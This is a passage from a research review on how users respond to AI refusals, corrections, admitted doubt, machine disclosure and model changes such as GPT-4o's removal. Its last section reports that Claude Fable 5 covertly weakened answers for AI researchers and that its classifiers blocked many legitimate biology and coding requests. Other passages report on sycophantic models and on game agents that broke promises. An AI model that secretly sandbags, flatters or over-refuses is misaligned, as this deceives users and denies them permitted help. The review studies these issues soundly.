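The votes in Pasch's study suggest that users tolerate some openness. Replies that voiced an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary replies, while ethical refusals won 4%. One such reply discouraged gambling and then supplied the betting formulas the user wanted. Replies like that may withhold very little, so they do not directly test open partial compliance.

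Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a partial answer may still contain harmful information, or may make the assistant seem to approve of a harmful aim. They give no precise rules for what to share and what to withhold. Concealing a refusal is also a problem for developers whose rules require assistants to be honest about refusing.

### What models and reward models preferred

Zheng and colleagues gave nine language models their full set of 45 questions and another 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but may be harmless in context. Each question came with no motive, a benign motive or a malicious one. The models often answered the innocent-sounding questions when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. OLMo 2 was the most cautious, the GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. When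 the motive was malicious, partial compliance was the least common kind of refusal.

That finding describes models from before GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make its output safe instead of just accepting or rejecting each request. The training rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. Compared with the earlier model o3, GPT-5 gave fewer flat refusals and more redirections and partial answers without actionable detail. Human raters preferred the new style, but this doesn't mean they preferred concealment, because a partial answer can state what it omits.

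Six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, also scored the five kinds of reply. Unlike the participants, most of these models gave great weight to the user's motive. Skywork-Reward-Llama, for example, scored a direct refusal at −0.68 when the motive was benign and at 1.62 when it was malicious, measured in standard deviations from its average score. Its score for a full answer fell from 1.26 to −0.53.

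On the 45 innocent-sounding questions, four of the six reward models ranked partial compliance last of the five replies when the motive was malicious. When the motive was benign, four ranked it as the best kind of refusal, as the participants did. On CASE-Bench, four models ranked it last for benign motives and four for malicious ones, but only three did so for both.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models push assistants away from the refusals that users prefer. The conclusion is weaker for benign requests that sound innocent, where most reward models agreed with participants. Where they disagreed, the reward models were not obviously wrong, since a developer could reasonably want an assistant to refuse a blackmailer openly. Participants also preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when their motive was malicious, so a developer who trained a reward model to copy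 participants' ratings would teach it to favour helping the blackmailer.

### Repeated refusals

A single refusal may matter less to users who also see many other replies from the same assistant. In an experiment for *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each evaluate an AI's replies to 18 questions. For one group, the AI answered every question, and half of its answers were false. For the other four groups, it declined two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. The reason was missing or conflicting information, so these refusals concerned knowledge rather than rules.

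On a five-point scale, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2, however often the AI refused. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 when the AI refused twice, but only to 1.41 when it refused four times, an increase that was not statistically significant. An assistant that often refuses may therefore gain little by explaining each refusal.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A developer who trained an assistant on satisfaction ratings could therefore teach it to guess. Refusing some questions also did not lead participants to think the AI's other answers were more accurate.

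But their displeasure at individual refusals did not carry over to their ratings of the AI as a whole. These ratings combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and the intention to use the system again, and did not differ significantly between the five groups. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a direct refusal had cut willingness to use the chatbot again by almost three points out of seven, but people gave that rating immediately after the refusal, so it may exaggerate the lasting damage. Still, an AI that is wrong half the time is a low standard for comparison, and a reliable assistant might lose more by refusing.

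Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the AIs that did refuse. They were also worse than other participants at telling its true answers from its false ones, so an assistant that guessed to please them would mislead people who are less able to notice its errors.

### What users do after a refusal

None of these experiments recorded whether users rephrased a refused request, explained its purpose, took up an alternative or left. Zheng et al. and Nahar et al. asked participants about future use, but people's intentions may not match what they later do. Participants in both experiments saw fixed replies and could not respond to a refusal.

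The interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* suggest how refusals might weaken cooperation. One man told the model that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He had not asked for any, so the refusal was probably a mistake. Afterwards he no longer felt that the model was on his side and wondered what it would do with his information. A user who feels that way may well disclose less. Another user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend and was angry when it would not discuss something, because he thought friends should talk about everything. His anger fits the idea that a refusal can hurt more when the user likes the assistant. However, only six of the 16 interviewees were users, and the rest were mental health professionals.

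Pasch excluded 7,539 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users sent more than one message, partly because later messages might refine the request or try to get round a refusal. Those messages could provide some of the missing evidence on whether users respond to a refusal by explaining what they need or by trying to trick the model.

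## Experiments on correction, admitted doubt and disclosure

An assistant that agrees to help can still disappoint a user by being honest, whether it contradicts them, admits that it does not know something, or says that it is a machine. Experiments on these acts have more often recorded what people did next than experiments on refusals have. In several, people's ratings of a machine poorly predicted how they treated it.

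### Disagreement and correction

Myra Cheng and five colleagues studied unwelcome advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers in 51% of cases. People used to these assistants therefore had some reason to expect support, although the researchers did not measure participants' expectations.

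They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the verdict against them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. One version of the AI endorsed their actions and the other disapproved.

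The table shows how disapproval changed participants' answers compared with support, in scale points estimated from the researchers' regression models.

| Answer | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | −2.07 | −1.55 | −1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +1.34 | +1.04 | +0.49 |
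| Quality of the reply | −0.64 | −0.90 | −0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | −0.47 | −0.68 | −0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | −0.83 | −0.96 | −0.61 |

People rated the disapproving adviser lower, but it changed their minds about the dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had supported them. If cooperation includes weighing advice and accepting a valid correction, the disapproving adviser got more cooperation.

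The experiments can't show how much of the difference in ratings came from disliking criticism and how much from enjoying praise. The researchers had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as support. In the live chats, the AI heard only one side of each conflict, so its disapproval may sometimes have been unfair. Only the imagined disputes came with an outside verdict. The researchers recorded whether people intended to use the AI again, but didn't track whether they did.

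In one experiment, people accepted warm, informal replies about as much as neutral, machine-like ones, with no measurable difference between them. Tone did affect trust in the adviser's integrity. Disapproval lowered that trust by 0.61 points overall, but the interaction between tone and content was 0.57 points, which suggests that a warm tone removed most of the loss. The interaction estimate is imprecise, and it could instead mean that people trusted warm flattery less.

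People also change their minds about facts when an AI contradicts them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that in 21.0% of all responses, participants switched sides to agree with an AI that had opposed them. In another 22.1%, their belief stayed the same whatever the AI suggested. Switching is an improvement only when the AI is right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that people weighed the correction.

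Trust may affect who accepts a correction. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI argues against conspiracy theories that people believe. It combines its own data with two earlier experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues, for 2,594 people in total. The conversations reduced belief in the theories more among people who said they generally trusted new AI technologies like ChatGPT, and the evidence for this difference was strong (a Bayes factor of about 29).

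This fits Burgoon's theory if trust in AI works like communicator reward valence. But the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it, so people who trust AI may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to persuade. The trust question was also about AI in general, not the assistant that corrected them.

### Admitting doubt

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, tested how people respond when an AI hedges. In their experiment, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically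 significant.

A researcher who recorded only trust and agreement would have concluded that hedging did harm, even though hedging can make users more accurate. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and hedges on 20 answers, 12 of which are wrong. A user who follows every answer is right 80 times. If she instead checks the 20 hedged answers in a reliable reference book, she corrects the 12 mistakes and is right 92 times. She agrees with the assistant on 88 answers instead of 100, but hedging is meant to reduce reliance on doubtful answers.

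If the hedges instead made her doubt everything and ignore the assistant, and she could answer only half the questions herself, she would be right 50 times. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to record agreement with right and wrong answers separately. A useful fall in reliance occurs mostly on the wrong answers. If people also reject right answers that the assistant gave without hedging, the assistant has lost cooperation.

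Users can also respond to an assistant's doubt by supplying the missing information. If an assistant says it can't judge whether a painkiller is safe without knowing what else the user takes, a cooperative user lists their other medicines. Experiments with fixed replies can't show whether doubt makes users more or less willing to share such information.

An assistant that admits it does not know and gives no answer at all may dissatisfy users only briefly. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment gave low ratings to admissions of ignorance, but those ratings did not carry over to their opinion of the AI as a whole.

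How often assistants admit doubt varies greatly from one to another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions it does not answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

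Someone who moves from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Argon will hear "I don't know" much more often on questions that neither model can answer. If they expect a confident reply because the old assistant always gave one, they may mistake the new assistant's honesty for a lack of ability. Researchers could test this by assigning models at random and comparing people who are new to a model that often abstains with people who are used to one.

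### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that a model should also say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. It could still keep a role, answering yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" but not to "Are you a human?" In their tests, which covered 7,000 text and 42,000 voice interactions, models often disclosed that they were AIs under ordinary instructions, much less often when playing a human character, and almost never when told to hide it.

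Gausen and colleagues tested models and did not measure how users reacted. Most experiments on users' reactions have studied disclosure that nobody requested. A person who asks whether she is talking to a machine already suspects it and wants to know, so she may take the answer better than someone who is told without asking.

In the best-known experiment, *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Luo and colleagues report that disclosing the chatbot before the conversation began reduced purchases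 by more than 79.7%.

Disclosure also made the calls much shorter. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came later. But customers who are told late may already have said things they would not have told a machine.

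This is strong evidence about behaviour, but purchases measure cooperation imperfectly. A customer who turns down an unsolicited financial product may be making a sensible decision, whoever is selling it. The curt answers and short calls are closer to what an assistant would encounter if its users stopped cooperating.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a larger field experiment, in which the automated dispatcher of YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, called 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability that a driver responded by about 11%. This is a smaller effect than the one found among bank customers, but the two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that truck drivers minded less. Still, a driver stands to gain work from a dispatcher's call, which may give him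 a better reason to keep talking to a machine.

Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words. Responses rose by more than 5.6%, conversations became at least 24.9% longer, and drivers were more likely to say that they would accept an order and more willing to give the chatbot information. Results still improved when a chatbot with these features disclosed what it was. A company could therefore recover some of the cooperation lost through disclosure without concealing anything, though the filler words would still imitate human hesitation.

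Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI matters much less when people already know it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The conversation moved people's attitudes towards the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The label also barely changed how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label could hardly have surprised them.

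A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. This cut the change in attitudes to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. But they also argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). They were scrutinising the chatbot's case more closely, which is a reasonable response to learning that it has a hidden aim. Everyone had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused to talk.

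Cheng and her colleagues found a similar split between ratings and influence. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although AI had written all the replies. The AI label lowered ratings of quality by 0.64 points, trust in the adviser's ability by 0.56, trust in its integrity by 1.09 and willingness to seek its advice again by 0.67. But the label made no significant difference to how much the advice changed participants' judgment of the dispute.

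### Cooperation games with machines

Economists measure cooperation with games in which people can gain by taking advantage of a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but their combined score is highest when both cooperate.

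Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play this game for at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of believing the partner was a person or a bot.

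Participants cooperated slightly more with bots than with human partners (46% against 41%), because people's cooperation with one another declined over time while the bots kept theirs steady. But participants cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosure reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done so far.

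The researchers also told 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as they would a human, but this had practically no effect. Good experience did not remove the prejudice either, since the difference lasted through all 50 rounds. The bots' learning may have contributed to this. They lowered their target payoff when people defected, and a bot with a lower target was less likely to try to restore cooperation. Bots that disclosed what they were met more defection and so lowered their targets further.

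One explanation is that people defect to protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this against the idea that people defect to take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. Participants played each game only once, so they didn't have to worry about revenge or reputation.

Their clearest test was the trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then split the gains, giving each 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. By then, the second player knows that the first has cooperated, so fear of being cheated can't explain taking the 100. Each point was worth two cents, so betraying the partner earned an extra 60 cents.

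In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. The table compares the two countries and, for the trust game, shows the second player's expectations and choices.

| Game and country | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
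|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, United States | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken, United States | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt, United States | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Trust game, Japan | 82% | 70% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 48% | 45% | 41% | 42% |

Americans expected AI partners to be about as cooperative as human ones, but were less than half as likely to return an AI's trust as a human's. They also reported feeling guilty about exploiting people but not machines. Violated predictions can't explain this, because the AI did what most of the second players had predicted. The difference seems to come from what people thought they owed their partner.

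In the stag hunt, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. People did not cooperate significantly less with AI than with humans in this game. Karpus and colleagues take this as evidence that people defect against machines for gain, not from a wish to beat them. But the American sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest difference, and a later, much larger experiment found a difference of about that size.

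The paper's summary says that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, but the results show only that it was weaker than in the United States. Among players who knew or predicted that their partner would cooperate, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. This difference was not statistically significant, but a larger experiment might confirm it. Japanese players who exploited an AI felt much guiltier than Americans who did so (2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

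People may find it easy to exploit a machine because nobody seems to lose by it. In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), however, a real person could lose. The experiment had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a real participant, who received the winnings.

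People still treated the partner worse when ChatGPT made the decision. The share who trusted the partner fell from 74% to 62%, and cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the stag hunt. Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce these drops. Unlike Karpus's American players, these participants thought the AI was somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than people, so their lower expectations may explain part of the result.

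When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Knowing that a machine was involved therefore did harm, but merely suspecting it had no measurable harmful effect. This may be partly because Dvorak and colleagues had participants make separate decisions for the human and ChatGPT only when they could tell the two apart. Seeing those choices side by side may have encouraged participants to treat the two differently.

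The most recent experiment shows that a machine can disclose what it is and still receive as much cooperation as a person. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Each AI partner had a selfish persona, a cooperative one that always tried to help, or a fair one that balanced both sides' interests while slightly favouring its own.

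Participants cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation for the cooperative ones. Yet they rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. They often exploited these agents by agreeing to cooperate and then breaking the agreement. This counts against the idea that people will treat a rewarding communicator well.

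The fair agents sometimes broke promises too, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents did so occasionally. The personas differed in several ways at once, so the broken promises may not have caused the extra cooperation, and breaking promises would fail any standard of honesty. The finding therefore does not justify designing an assistant to lie occasionally. An agent could instead say openly that it will stop cooperating with people who take advantage of it, but the researchers did not test this.

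The main results were the same when participants did not know what kind of partner they had. People may therefore have exploited the cooperative agents largely because they could rely on the agents to give way, rather than because of the label.

In all these games, unlike in ordinary use of an assistant, the machine acts for somebody other than the person dealing with it. Karpus and colleagues explain that they study such machines, for example another driver's self-driving car, and not tools that people use for their own purposes. A player gains 60 cents by betraying an AI, but a user who gives an assistant false or incomplete information usually gets worse help. The sales chatbot and the freight dispatcher also worked for a company, not for the person who answered the phone.

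Of the three acts, only disclosure has good evidence of reducing cooperation, and that evidence comes mainly from studies of machines that serve someone else's interests. Disagreement lowered ratings and intended reuse, but people took the criticism seriously. Admitting doubt lowered confidence and agreement, but it improved people's performance in the studies that checked the answers. A developer who relied only on ratings would mistake disagreement and admitted doubt for failures, and could fail to notice people exploiting machines they say they like.

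## Complaints and behaviour after changes to deployed assistants

Changes to deployed assistants work as rough natural experiments on expectations that users have formed over a long time, whereas experimenters usually have a few minutes to give participants an expectation. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, and regular users knew well how it answered. Such changes are evidence about correct but unwelcome behaviour only if the new behaviour was correct. We can learn about cooperation from them only if someone measured what users did as well as what they said. Whether users had any warning also matters.

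### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the few users who had tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

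The new behaviour was incorrect by OpenAI's own standard, because the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so complaints about it were objections to flattery. The withdrawal is more relevant to this report because it took praise away from people who may have enjoyed it. OpenAI's tests before the launch covered usage patterns as well as ratings, but its two statements on the episode give no figures for use before or after the withdrawal.

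OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it to users. The company promised to announce even small changes in future. In January 2026, for example, it listed a more conversational default tone for GPT-5.2 Instant in its release notes.

### The loss and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

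OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If that description is accurate, GPT-5's behaviour was correct in at least one respect. But users also lost a tool they had built their work around, and the right to choose it, and neither loss depended on whether GPT-5's replies were correct.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One person who used it in a creative business complained of getting no notice.

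Many posts were about what OpenAI ought to do. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, calling this a basic right. This is a prescriptive expectation of the company that could be violated even if GPT-5 answered every question perfectly. Claims about rights appeared in about half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", compared with 15% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice only indirectly or not at all. Lai suggests that coercion turned private grievances into a collective protest. However, people who already see a change as a violation of their rights are more likely to call it forced, so the wording may be a result of their anger rather than a cause.

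Users also called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim by clinically assessing several generations of GPT models, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, some users were mistaken about what they had lost, though a model can be as empathetic as its predecessor and still sound unfamiliar.

Lai found few reports of people moving to another service. This is weak evidence that users stayed, because someone who has left has less reason to post under a hashtag asking for the model back.

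When OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Nearly everyone used other models, but many people simply use the default. If OpenAI's total included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. The figure also leaves out anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT.

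OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before the second removal, and users still protested. The notice may have reduced complaints, but comparing the size of the two protests would not show whether it did, because by February the protesters were better organised and OpenAI had released two newer models.

### Counting violated expectations on Reddit

Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, tried to measure how GPT-5's release violated users' expectations. They collected 22,411 comments from four Reddit forums, 937 from before the release and 21,474 from after. They used word lists to identify what users wanted, such as warmth or reliability, and signs of tension, such as disappointment or loss.

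Explicit expectation violations appeared in 499 comments, or 2.23%. The most common wording, "not what I expected", appeared 234 times. There were 187 remarks that the model had worked better in the past, and in 156 comments the writers said they had imagined something different. The average automated sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.479 to 0.435 after the release but remained positive. The share of comments raising concerns about performance rose from 11% to 13%, and the share raising concerns about safety rose from 6.6% to 8.6%.

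Shang and Liu also report an "expectation–reality gap" of −0.269. Their formula subtracts the sentiment of an expectation from the sentiment of the matching reality and averages the differences:

G = (1/n) Σ (sentiment of realityᵢ − sentiment of expectationᵢ)

Measuring the gap between expectations and reality requires paired comments, ideally the same person's hopes and later verdict. But the data had 133 comments about expectations from before the release and 3,412 about reality from after it, so most of the later comments could not be paired. The result can only compare two groups of comments. If enthusiasts post before a release and people with problems post after it, the gap will be negative even if nobody changed their mind.

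The 2.23% also doesn't measure the share of users whose expectations GPT-5 violated, because it comes from a word list. The list misses a complaint such as "where did my friend go?" and may count a pleasant surprise that begins "not what I expected". It doesn't distinguish users who lost a reliable coding assistant from users who lost unearned praise, although only the second group is complaining about correct behaviour.

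There are other reasons to treat these figures as rough. AI models did most of the research and writing, and the paper acknowledges that one of them sometimes used synthetic data. The paper also gives the number of user types as both 10 and 11. In a separate test of models' personalities, GPT-5's replies had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, and scored zero for both warmth and formality. Replies that short suggest the test failed, though Shang and Liu take the result as support for users' complaints.

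In a much larger study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) compare GPT-5 with other releases. They collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025, used a language model to classify each post's tone, and compared equal periods before and after each release. The table shows the change in the share of positive and negative posts, in percentage points.

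| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Prominent topics afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding with the newly available Claude Code |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of GPT-4o, forced upgrades, seemingly worse performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Missing features, unreliability, Elon Musk's politics |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime and failed access |

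GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the data. The release of GPT-5.1 partly reversed this, mainly because complaints about removed features became less common and to a lesser extent because of new enthusiasm.

The release of DeepSeek R1 shows why a rise in negative posts is hard to interpret. It did not replace an assistant people were used to, yet its reception was worse than GPT-5's. The number of posts about DeepSeek rose from 119 to 2,253, so most of the later posts probably came from people who had not posted before. Many of them were angry because they couldn't get the model to load.

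Companies can also raise expectations that they then fail to meet. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change Rahimzadeh and colleagues found in any topic. OpenAI had demonstrated real-time voice and video features that most people could not yet use. The complaints were mostly about these missing features rather than the model's text replies.

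Expectations also seem to become firmer with experience. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,568 requests for help on the main ChatGPT forum. Between January 2023 and November 2025, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while the share saying it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People can only complain that a product has stopped working as usual once they know what it usually does.

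But Dai and colleagues warn that posts reflect what people find worth posting, often something new or upsetting. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT rose steadily after May 2024, yet a usage study they cite classed only 1.9% of messages as companionship or social and emotional matters. A small part of ordinary use can therefore account for much of the public discussion.

A few committed people can also produce a large protest. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag over eight months, or about one for every 8,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025. The posts are good evidence of why some people were upset, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many were.

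### Switching models during sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Wu describes how this switching became part of the dispute over GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was still officially available.

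Suppose a woman who has chosen GPT-4o is telling it about her divorce, and the next reply comes from a more reserved model. The switch may be correct for safety reasons if she is in danger and the second model handles crises better. If she is only sad, it may be unnecessary. OpenAI had given a general warning, but a user who had not read the announcement would not have expected it to happen.

Expectancy violations theory does not fit this case neatly, because the communicator has changed as well as the behaviour. If the woman doesn't notice the switch, she may think GPT-4o has turned cold, and may excuse the change because of months of goodwill. If she does notice, she has no such history with the new model, and she may be angry at OpenAI.

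Wu studied only posts with the #keep4o hashtag, and most of the people who wrote them wanted the model back. The sample would therefore include few people who welcomed a more careful reply or never noticed the difference. The posts also can't show whether people disclosed less after a switch, which would be the most worrying loss of cooperation in a conversation about someone's safety.

### Claude Fable 5's visible and hidden limits

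Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of restriction. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead if an automated classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the new model's abilities. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and estimated that it affected under 5% of sessions. It also warned them at launch that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

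Under the other restriction, Fable 5 could deliberately weaken its answers when someone asked for help developing advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. The company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within hours of the launch, researchers and developers were accusing it of secret sabotage.

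Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with visible ones. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be ready sooner and be narrower, with fewer false alarms. This is a real advantage, but with the limits hidden, users could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the best that Fable 5 could do.

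Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred partial compliance to open refusals, and a weakened answer that looks like a full one is a more extreme form of partial compliance. But nobody told those participants that the chatbot was withholding anything, whereas Fable 5's users learned about the hidden limits from the system card before most of them could have encountered one. Their reaction suggests that people can like answers with hidden limits until they learn that something is being withheld.

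However, the comparison between visible and hidden limits is confounded. The hidden limits affected AI researchers, who are unusually likely to read system cards and complain in public, and many of them also objected to the policy itself. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering others, and Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Making the restriction visible did not answer those objections. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credited Anthropic with acting quickly but added that the change did not fully address the broken trust.

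The visible limits were often wrong, by Anthropic's account. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it narrowed the biology classifier in August, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People who had complained about fallbacks on questions about their lab results were therefore largely right. Programmers made similar complaints about ordinary software work, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 in September.

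These limits affected some users much more than the overall averages suggest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, which first let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused and then counted those refusals as failures. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A biologist could therefore run into the restrictions throughout the day, even though most users might never notice them.

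The 5% and the 85% measure how often the classifiers intervened, and none of these figures shows how users behaved after a fallback. A fall in Fable 5's use would also be hard to attribute to fallbacks, because Anthropic suspended access to the model for a time and had planned to charge subscribers extra for it from 23 June.

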